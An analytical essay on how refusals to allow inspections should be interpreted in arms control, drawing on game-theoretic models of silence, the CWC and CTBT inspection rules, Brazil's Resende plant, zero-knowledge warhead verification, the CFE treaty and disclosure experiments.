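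Saddam Hussein reasoned this way during the 1990s. American forces captured recordings of his meetings after the 2003 invasion, and Pauly uses them to trace how Iraq's leaders came to believe that no amount of compliance would end the sanctions. Saddam told his advisers that Iraq could "have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors". This private remark is better evidence of his beliefs than a public complaint would be, though leaders also make excuses to their advisers.

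South Africa's leaders similarly expected no relief from conceding on nuclear weapons alone, because other governments were also punishing the country for apartheid. They really were hiding a bomb, but a government without one would have had the same reason to refuse.

An accuser can make a refusal more informative by attaching a separate penalty to each demand, so that meeting one demand brings some relief. The accuser can also restrain allies who might spoil the bargain, and show the target what the accuser already knows. Before Libya gave up its nuclear programme in 2003, the United States and Britain shared intelligence with Libya that came from inside the smuggling network that had supplied it. Libya could see that a confession would reveal little new. If the target still refuses after such steps, fear of being punished even if it complies is a weaker excuse.

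### Why some accusers keep quiet

Governments that enforce an agreement can also have a reason to avoid a public refusal. News of a violation may lead the violator's neighbours to arm in self-defence, and may persuade other members that breaking the rules is common and has few consequences. Publicity helps if the enforcer can make the violator stop, because everyone sees that the rule is enforced. If the enforcer cannot, and expects others to follow the violator's example, it may do better to hide what it knows.

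The United States kept quiet about Israel's nuclear weapon. By 1969 it had concluded that Israel had one and would not give it up, and it feared that Arab states would seek their own bombs or Soviet protection. President Nixon reached an understanding with Prime Minister Golda Meir that Israel would neither test nor announce a weapon. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, wrote that summer that "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself". But when the United States discovered South Korea's nuclear weapons programme in 1975, it shared what it knew because it expected pressure to work.

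An audience therefore can't take the lack of a public accusation as evidence of compliance, since the enforcer may know about a violation and prefer not to ask. When a government that depends on an agreement does go public, it risks a refusal that everyone can see, which is some reason to think that it wants the access. This reasoning doesn't apply to an accuser that would welcome the agreement's collapse, because a public refusal is no risk to it.

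### Filters, costs and neutral drafting

The negotiators of the chemical weapons treaty saw that states might misuse inspection requests. In 1987 the draft would probably have let every request proceed without screening. A Soviet negotiator, Nikita Smidovich, asked for measures to stop states using inspections for other purposes, and the Federation of American Scientists warned of frivolous requests to see secret sites unrelated to chemical weapons.

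The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its 41-member Executive Council 12 hours to stop an inspection if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the convention's scope. This takes a three-quarters majority, so inspections go ahead by default. Under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which has not entered into force, an inspection goes ahead only if at least 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's council approve it. This rule blocks more abusive requests than the chemical rule, which stops only the most blatant ones, but it also lets a violator escape inspection if it has enough allies on the council.

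A filter can help honest accusers as well as inspected parties. Using the figures in the earlier table, if it cut the chance that a demand was excessive from 25% to 10%, the probability that a refusal indicated a violation would rise from 59% to 81%.

Both treaties also allow penalties against the requester. After an inspection, the chemical weapons council reviews whether the requesting state abused its right and, if so, considers charging it some of the cost. This does little to discourage an accuser that expects a refusal, because it doesn't expect an inspection to take place. The test-ban treaty deals with this better, because if its council turns down a request as frivolous or abusive, it can charge the requester for the preparations and suspend its right to request inspections or to sit on the council. Penalties may also deter sincere requesters. No state requested a challenge inspection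 in the chemical convention's first 25 years, although fear of penalties is only one possible reason.

A bluffing accuser has more to fear from acceptance. If the obligations are mutual, as they were in the 1984 proposal, an accuser that inflates its demand may have to open its own secret sites. American officials realised this in 1987. The Federation of American Scientists likewise expected the threat of retaliation in kind to deter frivolous requests. Tass's complaint about privately owned plants points to a weakness in this safeguard, because an accuser can choose terms that are formally equal but burden it much less than the other side.

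Instead, the accuser could give its evidence to a neutral inspectorate, which would decide which sites to visit and how much it needed to see. An inspectorate that only wanted to know whether the party was violating would choose the demand that best separated compliant parties from violators, which in the secrecy example means keeping C at 0.5. The audience would then have less reason to wonder about the accuser's motives. This works only if the audience and the inspected party believe that the inspectorate is neutral, and Iran's demand that the IAEA condemn the attacks on its sites shows how hard that can be. The accuser also regains some control over the demand if the inspectorate relies on the accuser's intelligence to choose sites.

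## The case for limiting by rule what may be inferred from silence

Governments can also decide in advance how much a refusal will count. In American criminal trials, for example, a jury may not treat a defendant's decision not to testify as evidence of guilt. Supporters of such rules argue that governments can partly choose how much a refusal reveals, because parties adapt to the rule they face. In the secrecy example, when compliant parties could lose at most 1 by disclosing, the chance that a refusing party was in violation was either 25% or 100%, depending on what the parties expected, and an announced rule could determine which.

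### How protected silence can help people who speak

The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham objected in the 1820s that innocent people want to speak, so a right to silence helps only the guilty. Seidmann and Stein (2000), in *The Right to Silence Helps the Innocent*, accept that only the guilty use the right but argue that the innocent benefit anyway. If silence counts against guilty suspects, they will tell lies that resemble an innocent person's story. Jurors know this, so they discount every story they can't check, including the true ones. If silence is safe, many guilty suspects prefer it to a lie that a witness might expose, so the stories jurors hear become more believable.

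In their numerical example, the suspect has met a witness once, either at the crime or on one of three innocent occasions. The witness never lies but confuses the crime with one of the innocent occasions. The probability is 5/12 for the first occasion and 7/24 for each of the other two. A guilty suspect who claims an innocent meeting avoids being caught in the lie only by naming the occasion that the witness has confused with the crime. The jury convicts if it is more than 90% sure of guilt, and a confession brings only a small reduction in sentence.

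Suppose that 2,400 of 3,200 suspects are guilty. The model then gives these results:

| | Jury may infer guilt from silence | Jury may not |
|---|---|---|
| What guilty suspects do | Lie | Stay silent |
| Guilty suspects acquitted | 700 | 1,400 |
| Innocent suspects convicted | 25 | 0 |

When the jury may infer guilt from silence, three-quarters of the guilty claim to have been at the first occasion, because the witness is most likely to confuse it with the crime. The jury therefore sometimes convicts innocent people who really were there. If a rule forbids that inference, the guilty stay silent, so anyone whose story fits the witness's report must be innocent.

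The rule frees 28 more guilty suspects for each innocent one it saves, whereas a 90% standard of proof implies that a wrongful conviction is only nine times as bad as a wrongful acquittal. Seidmann and Stein acknowledge that the rule lowers social welfare in this kind of model. They describe another model in which it raises welfare because serious offenders stay silent, so juries can believe minor offenders who confess.

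The rule protects the innocent only when the other evidence is moderately strong, putting the initial probability of guilt between 69% and 77%. Below that range, the jury acquits innocent suspects with or without the rule, so the rule helps only the guilty. Above it, the jury would convict a silent suspect on the other evidence, so the rule changes nothing.

England provided a partial test in 1994, when a new law let courts draw some adverse inferences from silence under police questioning. Seidmann and Stein compare two studies of the same police stations, one from before the change and one from after. The share of suspects who refused all questions fell from 10% to 6%, and the share who refused some fell from 13% to 10%. The confession rate did not change significantly. This fits the prediction that suspects who give up silence switch to denials, although other things changed in those years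 too. The theory does not easily explain why more than three-quarters of suspects answered every question even before 1994, since it is unlikely that nearly all of them were innocent or faced overwhelming evidence.

### When innocent people also want to stay silent

*The Effects of a Right to Silence* (Seidmann, 2005) extends the argument to a fuller model in which suspects know whether they are guilty but not what witnesses have reported. The right to silence can again reduce wrongful convictions, and may lower the overall conviction rate without affecting confessions.

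Both versions assume that evidence never contradicts a true story. Leshem (2009), in *The Benefits of a Right to Silence for the Innocent*, drops this assumption, because an innocent person may misremember an alibi or perform badly under cross-examination. Suppose there is a 30% chance that evidence will wrongly contradict a true statement, but only a 10% chance that other evidence will wrongly incriminate the suspect. Silence is then safer, as long as the jury may not convict for silence alone. In this model, the right to silence helps innocent people who use it as well as those who speak.

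Leshem finds that the jury still decides less accurately whenever the right to silence changes what suspects do, because it has to ignore informative silence. The case for the right therefore depends on giving extra weight to the innocent. Mialon (2005) reaches a stricter conclusion about silence at trial. *An economic theory of the Fifth Amendment* finds that the right can improve welfare only if juries are unduly biased against defendants.

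*Designing Interrogations* (Ispano and Vida, 2023) shows, however, that protecting silence can improve the investigator's own decisions if a suspect who is prosecuted after staying silent suffers less than one caught lying. Some guilty suspects then choose silence over lies, so the investigator can trust denials more. Seidmann's model doesn't include this difference in treatment, which is why the investigator never gains from protecting silence there.

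### Why a rule may add nothing

Economists who study "evidence games" reach a less favourable conclusion about rules. In these games, as in the unraveling model, a party can withhold evidence but not fake it. In *Evidence Games* (2017), Sergiu Hart, Ilan Kremer and Motty Perry show that, under fairly natural conditions, the outcome is the same whether a verifier commits to a rule in advance or judges the evidence after seeing it. Jacob Glazer and Ariel Rubinstein found in 2006 that a listener who can only accept or reject a request also gains nothing from commitment.

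In an invented example, 20 of 100 inspected parties can prove that they are compliant, 20 hold records proving a breach of 4 units, and 60 have no records and an average breach of 2 units. The verifier wants each punishment to match the breach. The 20 that can prove compliance disclose, and the other 80 stay silent. The silent parties' average breach is 2.5 units, so the verifier punishes each of them for a breach of that size.

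To get the 20 parties with damaging records to reveal them, the verifier has to promise that confessing will bring no more punishment than silence. It would then learn which parties had a breach of 4, but it could not use that knowledge to punish them more than the 60 others. The best single punishment for all 80 is still 2.5, so the verifier does no better by making the promise than by judging the parties afterwards.

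Like the unraveling theorem, this reasoning assumes that all parties want the mildest punishment and that disclosure does them no other harm. It also assumes that, for any belief the verifier holds, one punishment is best for the verifier, which does worse the further its choice is from that punishment. Hart and colleagues also assume a slight advantage to telling the truth, so that a party with nothing to gain by hiding evidence reveals it.

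The two literatures differ mainly because suspects in the interrogation models can lie. When silence is protected in those models, suspects who would otherwise lie stay silent, which makes true statements more credible. In an evidence game, parties cannot make false statements, so a rule that protects silence only encourages those with damaging evidence to hide it.

The two cases also differ in who stays silent. In Seidmann and Stein's model, only the guilty want to, so a rule can offer them silence without harming the innocent. In the example above, most silent parties have nothing to show. Making silence less damaging helps them, but it helps the parties hiding a breach just as much, and no promise can separate the two groups.

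In Ispano and Vida's model, committing to a rule can reduce errors when suspects are able to lie. In one of their examples, three-quarters of suspects are guilty, freeing a guilty suspect is as bad as prosecuting an innocent one, and being caught in a lie doubles what a suspect loses by being prosecuted. Out of 3,600 suspects, an investigator who judges each case afterwards frees 300 guilty suspects and prosecutes 200 innocent ones. An investigator who can commit to a rule frees only 100 guilty suspects and prosecutes the same number of innocent ones as before.

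Under the rule, the investigator promises to release some suspects who confess if the evidence against them turns out to be weak, which gives the rest a reason not to lie. Few investigators could keep that promise. But Ispano and Vida find that the investigator can do equally well without the promise by hearing the suspect's story, revealing strong evidence that casts doubt on it, and forgiving a lie if the suspect then withdraws it. An inspectorate could do the same with a doubtful declaration.

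### Which requests a rule should protect

Seidmann and Stein would not let a driver refuse a breath test without consequences. A drunk driver cannot fake a sober reading, so refusing the test is not a substitute for lying. Their test is whether the person could shape the evidence in ways that make innocent people less believable.

Inspectors request physical evidence and also interviews with scientists and written declarations, which are closer to testimony. A state has little control over the samples that inspectors take themselves, so protecting a refusal to allow sampling would not make anyone else's evidence more credible. Only the harm that access would do could excuse such a refusal. But if a verifier treats a missing declaration as proof of guilt, a violator will file a false one, and verifiers will then have more reason to doubt honest declarations. The argument for protecting silence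 is therefore stronger for a scientist who declines an interview than for a government that refuses access to a storage site.

The consequences of error matter too. Seidmann and Stein accept adverse inferences in civil cases, where wrongly favouring either side is about equally bad. By the same reasoning, a rule could let a refusal count towards a decision to send more inspectors but exclude it from a decision to go to war.

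### Three rules compared

The secrecy example, with 200 violators and 800 compliant parties, can show how different rules would work when a request threatens real secrets. C is again the most a compliant party can lose by disclosing, and a party found in violation loses 1.

The verifier could treat refusal as proof of a violation. It could treat refusal as a separate offence with a fixed penalty, here 0.5, and draw no conclusion about whether there was a violation. Or it could treat refusal only as grounds for further inquiry, using satellite images, testimony from defectors or samples from nearby land. Suppose this inquiry exposes 60% of violators and wrongly implicates 5% of compliant parties.

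| Rule | C | Compliant parties that refuse | Compliant parties found in violation | Violators that escape a finding | Total loss to compliant parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 400 |
| Proof | 2 | 400 | 400 | 0 | 600 |
| Fixed penalty | 1 | 400 | 0 | 200 | 300 |
| Fixed penalty | 2 | 600 | 0 | 200 | 350 |
| Further inquiry | 1 | 760 | 38 | 80 | 39 |
| Further inquiry | 2 | 780 | 39 | 80 | 40 |

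When C is 1, the only harm from treating refusal as proof of a violation is that compliant parties give up their secrets. But if the verifier has underestimated the value of those secrets and C is really 2, the rule condemns 400 compliant parties, twice the number of violators, and the verifier would have to keep applying it while knowing this.

A verifier that wanted only accurate punishments would gain almost nothing by committing to a rule when C is 2. Suppose it measures each error by the square of the gap between the punishment a party receives and the one it deserves. If it judged refusals afterwards, it would set the punishment at about 0.22. The best punishment it could commit to in advance is about 0.23, which reduces the total error by less than 0.1%. Disclosure costs break an assumption of the evidence games, but their conclusion still very nearly holds. A rule is worth much more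 when C is 1, because it can bring about the harsh equilibrium.

The fixed penalty never produces a false finding of violation, but it lets every violator keep its secret for half the penalty it would face if caught. If the fixed penalty were raised to 1, the same parties would refuse as under the proof rule. Compliant parties that refused would lose just as much, but their records would show a refusal to disclose, which they had actually committed, instead of a violation. That difference matters if a finding of violation could be used to justify an attack.

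A treaty can forbid its tribunal to infer a violation from a refusal, but other governments will still draw conclusions. If their suspicion adds to the fixed penalty, fewer compliant parties refuse. With C at 2, a penalty of 0.5 raises the probability of a violation after a refusal from 22% to 29%. With C at 1, any penalty above 0.25 eliminates the lenient equilibrium. Every compliant party then discloses, so a refusal proves a violation even though the tribunal is forbidden to infer one.

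The further-inquiry rule is the least sensitive to a mistake about C. Doubling C adds only one false finding. Nearly every compliant party refuses, so a refusal is almost worthless as evidence, and a finding has to depend on what the inquiry turns up. When C is 1, the chance that a refusing party has committed a violation is about 76% if the inquiry produces an incriminating result and about 10% if it finds nothing. The rule is a poor choice when outside evidence is weak. It also requires the verifier to investigate about 960 parties out of 1,000, which it may not be able to afford.

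The inquiry rule also depends on parties believing that a refusal will lead to nothing worse than an inquiry. *The Miranda Right to Silence in Criminal Trial* (2005) finds that a right to silence changes how often defendants stay silent only if they are completely confident that the court will respect it. Otherwise, the guilty prefer to claim innocence. The IAEA comes close to following the inquiry rule when it lists denial of access as a possible anomaly, but it cannot promise that the governments on its board will be as restrained.

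## Whether less intrusive options separate compliant from violating states

If a party refuses a check, the verifier can offer one that exposes less. If the party refuses that too, those who think silence signals a violation say the party no longer has an excuse. Those who think innocent parties also stay silent reply that the milder check may still expose too much, or that the party may not trust it to be as mild as the verifier promises.

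Economists call this method screening. The side that lacks information offers a menu of options and learns from the other side's choice. An insurer that can't tell careful drivers from careless ones may sell a cheaper policy with a large excess, which appeals more to careful drivers. In verification, the menu usually consists of a full inspection, one or more less intrusive checks, and refusal.

### What the menu has to achieve

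Suppose a full inspection costs a compliant party d, and a mild option costs it only a share k of that. The mild option exposes a violator with probability p, and a violator that it exposes loses 1. After a clean result, the verifier still puts the chance of a violation at q, which the party also counts as a loss. A party that refuses everything loses L. The mild option separates the two types if both conditions hold:

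compliant party accepts: k × d + q ≤ L

violator refuses: p + (1 − p) × q ≥ L

In words, a compliant party with costly secrets must prefer the mild option to refusal, and a violator must not gain by choosing it.

In the secrecy example, which has 200 violators and 800 compliant parties, L is the probability of guilt that the verifier assigns after a refusal. When compliant parties could lose up to 1 by disclosing, L was only 25% in the lenient equilibrium. Suppose the verifier adds an option that halves every loss from disclosure and still catches every violator. The largest loss is then 0.5, and only the harsh equilibrium remains, in which every compliant party accepts and a refusal proves a violation.

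The less intrusive option eliminates the lenient equilibrium without any threat from the verifier. Any option that brought the largest cost below 0.64 would do the same. If compliant parties could lose up to 2, halving the cost would leave a maximum of 1, at which both equilibria survive. The option would have to remove more than two-thirds of the cost.

Whether compliant parties gain from the offer of a mild option depends on the alternative. They lose a total of 200 when they all take it, compared with 400 if they all had to accept full inspections and 175 in the lenient equilibrium that the offer eliminates. Some compliant governments may therefore oppose offering a mild option.

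The result also depends on the option protecting every compliant party's secrets. If it fails to protect one compliant party in ten, perhaps because the secret and the evidence are the same object, those 80 parties refuse along with the 200 violators. The probability that a refusing party is a violator is then 71%.

### When the mild option misses violations

Less intrusive checks usually catch fewer violators. Suppose the option still halves disclosure costs but exposes only 60% of violators. If refusal means certain condemnation, a violator loses 1 by refusing and an average of about 0.64 by accepting, so it accepts. All 1,000 parties therefore take the check, and the verifier learns nothing from the choice itself. The check exposes 120 of the 200 violators and clears the other 80 along with the 800 compliant parties, so a party that passes still has a 9% chance of being a violator.

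A smaller penalty for refusing changes who accepts:

| Loss from refusing | Compliant parties that refuse | Violators that refuse | Chance of violation after a refusal | Chance of violation after a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 320 | 200 | 38% | 0% |
| 0.55 | 0 | 200 | 100% | 0% |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | No refusals | 9% |

The penalty of 0.55 for refusing separates the types completely, because it is more than any compliant party loses by accepting (at most 0.5) and less than a violator expects to lose (0.6). To maintain this separation, the verifier can punish refusing parties only a little more than half as much as violators caught by the check, even though it knows that every refusing party is guilty. If it punishes them more, or if other governments add sanctions, violators start accepting, refusals stop, and a clean result becomes less reassuring.

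Although the harsh threat identifies fewer violators, it deters violations slightly better, because a violator expects to lose 0.64 in the bottom row compared with 0.55 in the middle one.

Some options cannot separate compliant parties from violators at any penalty for refusal. If the mild check caught only 40% of violators, any penalty large enough to make every compliant party accept it would make the violators accept it too. Separation requires that the check's largest cost to a compliant party, as a fraction of the loss from being found guilty, be smaller than its chance of detecting a violation. Making a check gentler helps only if its cost falls enough to offset the lost detection.

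If the verifier still offers the full inspection alongside the mild check, it can also learn from which one a party chooses. With refusal condemned and the mild check at 60%, there is an equilibrium in which 184 compliant parties with small secrets choose the full inspection to clear themselves completely. This leaves a slightly higher share of violators among the parties that choose the mild check, and a party that passes it still has an 11% chance of being guilty.

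### Brazil's hidden centrifuges

The inspected party may propose the less intrusive option itself, as Brazil did in 2004, when it was about to open a uranium enrichment plant at Resende. Visiting IAEA inspectors found parts of the plant covered up. Brazil said that its centrifuges, the machines that enrich the uranium, had cost twenty years of research and a billion dollars, according to MercoPress' *IAEA and Brazil agree on atomic inspection* (2004). In May 2004, the Arms Control Association reported that Brazil had offered tests on the uranium entering and leaving the plant, and on the surrounding area.

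With its offer, Brazil tried to show inspectors where the uranium went without revealing how its centrifuges worked, in particular a design with two magnetic bearings instead of one. But the IAEA thought it needed a better view of the centrifuges to rule out diversion to a weapons programme.

Many outsiders took the secrecy as a bad sign. Brazil had run a covert weapons programme from 1975 until the late 1980s, and some observers estimated that Resende could produce enough highly enriched uranium for six bombs a year, which Brazil vigorously denied. Squassoni and Fite, in *Brazil as Litmus Test*, report that the secrecy suggested "negative intent" to people who already doubted that inspections could prevent diversion at such plants. But Brazil reportedly worried that two hours would not be long enough to cover the sensitive parts before inspectors came in.

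On 19 October Brazil let inspectors see the centrifuges' pipes and valves but kept the other components behind panels. The Arms Control Association's *Brazil, IAEA Reach Inspection Agreement* (2005) reports that five weeks later the IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, announced an agreement in principle that would allow "credible inspections" and protect commercial secrets. MercoPress described this as the IAEA accepting Brazil's restrictions, but Squassoni and Fite's account suggests that both sides made concessions. Brazil could shroud the bearings in the plant's first module but had to redesign the casings for later ones. The plan also called for extra containment and surveillance where uranium gas enters and leaves the centrifuges.

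These measures replaced some of what inspectors would have learned by seeing the centrifuges in full. IAEA officials were reportedly confident in the arrangement, which implies that a full view was not essential. Brazil's refusal to allow it was therefore weak evidence of diversion. A refusal to allow measurements of the uranium would have been much stronger evidence, because those measurements revealed little about the bearings.

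The Wisconsin Project's *Brazil's Nuclear Puzzle* argues that Brazil more likely wanted to conceal where its centrifuge design came from. In 1996, Brazilian police arrested Karl-Heinz Schaab, a German centrifuge expert wanted at home for selling blueprints to Iraq, and there was evidence that he and others had helped Brazil too. Brazil's science minister said that the technology was entirely Brazilian. A government with stolen blueprints and no plan to build a bomb would have made the same offer as one protecting its own invention. A less intrusive option tests only for the breach it can detect, so Brazil's acceptance of surveillance at Resende was evidence about the uranium but not about the blueprints. In 2005, Squassoni and Fite saw no evidence or reason to question Brazil's basic commitment to remaining without nuclear weapons.

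### Checking a warhead without seeing its design

At Resende, inspectors could measure the uranium without examining the machine. Inspectors verifying a treaty on dismantling warheads can't avoid the secret in this way, because they have to confirm that an object is a real warhead, and the features that make it real are secret. The usual proposal is an information barrier, a device that measures the warhead but displays only a pass or a fail. The owner then has to trust that the device leaks nothing, and the inspectors have to trust that nobody has rigged it.

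Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston suggested avoiding the sensitive measurement altogether by using a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for proving a claim while revealing nothing except that it is true. They illustrate it with marbles in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* (2012). Alice wants to convince Bob that two bags hold the same number of marbles without telling him how many. She prepares ten pairs of buckets, putting the same random number of marbles in both buckets of each pair. Bob opens nine pairs to check this. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of the remaining pair, and Bob counts the marbles in each bucket. If the totals match, the bags held the same number, but Bob can't work out that number because he doesn't know how many marbles were already in the buckets.

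For warheads, neutron detectors replace the buckets. The owner secretly preloads them with the negative of the image that a genuine warhead would produce. A beam of neutrons then passes through the inspected object. If the object matches a genuine warhead, its image and the negative add up to a uniform reading, the same as if no object had been there. Computer simulations in the three scientists' *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014) indicated that this method could reveal missing material without giving away any information about a genuine warhead.

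Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, built a simple version, with aluminium and steel cubes in place of a warhead. The matching object gave the expected featureless reading. Three altered arrangements stood out clearly. A fourth, with one steel cube swapped for aluminium, was marginal and needed a stricter criterion or repeated tests.

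The same paper calculates how often a cheating owner would escape detection. Suppose the owner presents nine fakes beside one genuine reference warhead, and prepares nine sets of detectors to match the fakes and one to match the reference. The inspector assigns the sets at random, so they all match by luck one time in ten. Otherwise there is a mismatch, which the test misses, say, 10% of the time. The owner therefore escapes detection 19% of the time (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1). In the secrecy example, a check with those odds would leave a 4.5% chance of guilt after a clean result, and two independent rounds would leave less than 1%. Repeating a less intrusive check can thus restore much of the detection it gives up, provided that each round exposes no more than the last.

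The design also makes the check riskier for violators than for compliant parties, because it guarantees secrecy only to an owner who follows the procedure. A fake disturbs the uniform reading, and the disturbance may reveal design information. Philippe and colleagues see this risk as a possible deterrent.

Later tests have come closer to real conditions. In *Demonstration and Concept of Operations for a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Passive Imaging Measurement*, Sweany, Marleau and colleagues (2025) ran twenty laboratory trials of a neutron camera that compares two objects. They judged its alarm rates high enough "to encourage treaty compliance". A menu doesn't require certain detection, only that a violator expect to lose more by accepting than by refusing, so this is the right standard.

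*Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026) reports a test with real uranium, in which a foil of highly enriched uranium stood in for the warhead and a plate of depleted uranium for the fake. The inspector saw only neutron counts from two brief time windows. The ratio between those counts was 0.372 for the foil and 0.482 for the plate, a difference of six standard deviations. An extra sheet of uranium of undisclosed thickness masked the true values. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (Engel and Danagoulian, 2019) had shown that this approach was feasible.

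Kowitt and colleagues built their instrument without digital electronics to win the owner's trust. Its circuit has about 500 ordinary components, large enough to X-ray or take apart, and the sensitive signal passes through only 15 of them. The inspectors could also supply ten copies of the instrument and let the owner destroy eight. If two copies were rigged, the chance that exactly those two survived would be 1 in 45. Such measures address the objection that a party may refuse because it doesn't believe the option is mild.

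Kowitt and colleagues have not yet tested their circuit on plutonium or on fakes with the right material in the wrong shape. Every comparison also needs a reference warhead that the inspector believes is genuine. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) describes how to confirm this as an open question, because the answer depends on classified knowledge of how a country has handled its stockpile. Inspectors could pick a warhead at random from a deployed missile, but that request may expose secrets. No state has yet tried to verify the dismantlement of warheads under an agreement with another. A government that refused one of these checks today could reasonably say that nobody had shown it to be safe for a real weapon.

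### A treaty that allows refusal

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which NATO and Warsaw Pact countries signed in 1990, let states refuse some inspections. It limited tanks, artillery, armoured vehicles, combat aircraft and attack helicopters. States had to admit inspectors to the sites where they had declared such equipment. Inspectors could also ask to search other areas of up to 65 square kilometres, but the host had two hours to accept or refuse.

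Under the inspection protocol (Federation of American Scientists, *Section VIII. Challenge Inspection Within Specified Areas*), a state that refused a challenge inspection had to give "all reasonable assurance" that the area contained no limited equipment. The refusal did not use up the inspecting state's quota, and its team could name another area at once. A state could not refuse every time, because it had to accept at least one such inspection a year, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Inspection* points out.

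Negotiators wanted to protect states from inspectors whose purpose had nothing to do with the treaty. This kept the penalty for refusing low, as in the top row of the table above. A state with a secret communications centre and a state with hidden tanks could both refuse, so a bare refusal was weak evidence of a violation. The assurance could be much more informative. The Federation of American Scientists' *Treaty Periods* notes that a state would find it hard to give one if reconnaissance photographs showed tanks in the area.

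Inside a site, the treaty had an unusually good way to make inspections less intrusive. Escorts could keep inspectors out of any entrance less than two metres wide, because none of the equipment the treaty limited would fit through it. States could therefore keep secrets behind narrow doors while barely reducing the chance of detecting a violation. Refusing to open a narrow door was no sign of a violation, but a state that refused to open a hangar had something to explain. The rule works because tanks are large, and it has no counterpart for documents or a few kilograms of uranium.

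American teams carried out one of these optional inspections in the treaty's first 120 days and six over the next three years. One of them, at Arkhangelsk in 1994, covered Russian coastal defence and naval aviation forces that routine inspections could not reach. The Federation of American Scientists' *Declared Site and Challenge Inspections Continue* mentions no refusals in those three years, although a history of completed inspections might leave them out. It records seven disputes over access, all at declared sites, where hosts had no right to refuse. In most of them, Belarusian, Ukrainian or Czech escorts argued that the part of the base the Americans wanted to see lay outside the site's boundary. Without the right to refuse, some hosts may therefore have disputed definitions instead, and outsiders find such disputes harder to count and interpret than refusals.

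Armenia refused a request under the treaty in December 1995, according to Turkish press reports that the Jamestown Foundation summarised. It agreed to let a Turkish team inspect Russian units on its territory, then withdrew its consent. Russia had already repudiated the treaty's limits on its forces in the Caucasus, so a violation is a plausible explanation. But Armenia and Turkey had no diplomatic relations, and Armenia may have objected to the inspectors' nationality. An offer to send a team from another country would have easily tested whether nationality was the reason.

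### What would settle the question

In the models, a refusal reveals more when the party had a trustworthy alternative that would have exposed few secrets. The models don't show how often real alternatives meet both conditions. For warhead checks, the owner's security officials are the best judges of how much a check would expose. If American and Russian laboratories each approved the same apparatus for use on their real warheads, secrecy would no longer explain a later refusal to use it. Independent teams could test how reliably the apparatus detects fakes by building the best fakes they can and trying to pass them off as genuine.

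The remaining evidence would have to come from the choices parties make. An inspectorate could record every option it offers, every answer it receives and whatever it later learns about the party. It could also assign the less intrusive option at random among routine inspections, so that suspicion of a party doesn't affect which offer it gets.

A less intrusive option separates compliant from violating states if it lowers the refusal rate of compliant states by a larger proportion. If compliant states refuse 75% of the time without the option and 10% with it, while violators always refuse, the likelihood ratio of a refusal rises from 1.3 to 10. If the option lowers both rates by the same proportion, it increases access, but a refusal is no stronger evidence of a violation than before. Resende is a single case in which the parties settled, and the conventional forces treaty left no clear count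 of refusals, so these rates can't be estimated from either.

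## Whether people read silence as the theory predicts

How often compliant parties refuse depends on how harshly they expect others to judge a refusal. The unraveling theorem assumes that receivers infer the worst from silence and that senders know this. Economists have tested both assumptions, mostly on students and shoppers.

### Guessing a hidden number

Jin and colleagues tested this with a two-player game. A computer gave one player, the sender, a whole number from 1 to 5, each equally likely. The sender could show it to the other player, the receiver, or stay silent, but could not lie. The receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more for higher guesses. Disclosure was free and the receiver knew that the sender had the number, so the usual innocent reasons for silence did not apply. In theory, receivers should guess 1 after silence,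 and every sender with a 2 or more should disclose.

The 324 subjects, mostly undergraduates, played 45 rounds each. Some kept the same role throughout and were told nothing between rounds. Others switched roles at random and saw the true number after every round.

| | No feedback | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Senders with a 1 who disclosed | 11% | 11% |
| Senders with a 2 | 42% | 50% |
| Senders with a 3 | 82% | 85% |
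| Senders with a 4 | 94% | 96% |
| Senders with a 5 | 97% | 95% |
| Average guess after silence | 2.24 | 1.90 |
| True average after silence | 1.73 | 1.68 |

Without feedback, receivers guessed about half a point too high after silence, which made it profitable to hide a 2. When asked afterwards what receivers had guessed in these cases, senders said 2.27 on average, which was almost exactly right. Receivers were worse at predicting senders. They thought that senders had disclosed 27% of the 2s, when the true figure was 42%, so they expected undisclosed numbers to be higher than they were.

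Even so, silence was strong evidence of a low number. Without feedback, senders stayed silent 884 times, and in 743 of those cases they had a 1 or a 2. In only 16 did they have a 5, the equivalent of a compliant party. Senders with a number below 5 stayed silent 42% of the time and those with a 5 only 3% of the time, a likelihood ratio of about 13 in favor of a number below 5. The theory was wrong mainly about senders with middling numbers, some of whom stayed silent along with those who had the lowest.

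Feedback eventually corrected the error. In the last 15 rounds, receivers with feedback guessed 1.50 on average when the true average was 1.46, while those without it guessed 2.18 when the true average was 1.59. Receivers who played once more for ten times the money made mistakes about as large as before, and telling players how often senders had disclosed each number made no significant difference. Jin and colleagues also estimated how naive each receiver was, and found that most either allowed almost fully for the sender's motives or almost entirely ignored them.

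An earlier experiment produced results closer to the theory. In *Theories and Tests of Blind Bidding in Sealed-bid Auctions*, Forsythe, Isaac and Palfrey (1989) set up laboratory markets in which only the seller knew an item's quality and could either reveal it or sell the item "blind". A model in which buyers "assume the worst" about blind items did not predict behaviour well at first, but it did after the prices and quality of those items had gradually fallen over repeated trading. Jin and colleagues caution that auctions can introduce biases. Still, both experiments suggest that people learn to distrust silence through experience rather than work it out beforehand.

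When Benndorf, Kübler and Normann (2015) replaced the receiver with a computer, which could not be naive, some senders still withheld information. Naive receivers therefore do not fully explain why senders withhold.

### Showing some things and hiding others

A party that refuses one request has often granted another. Farina and Leccese (2025), in *Hiding a Flaw?*, tested whether the contrast between disclosing one thing and withholding another makes people more suspicious. Half of their 120 subjects played the one-number game without feedback. The other half played a version in which the sender had two numbers and could show both, one or neither.

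Senders with two numbers disclosed more of the bad ones. The disclosure rate for 1s and 2s rose from 16.5% to 33.4%. These senders expected receivers to guess 1.97 for a hidden number if they hid both, but only 1.75 if they showed the other one.

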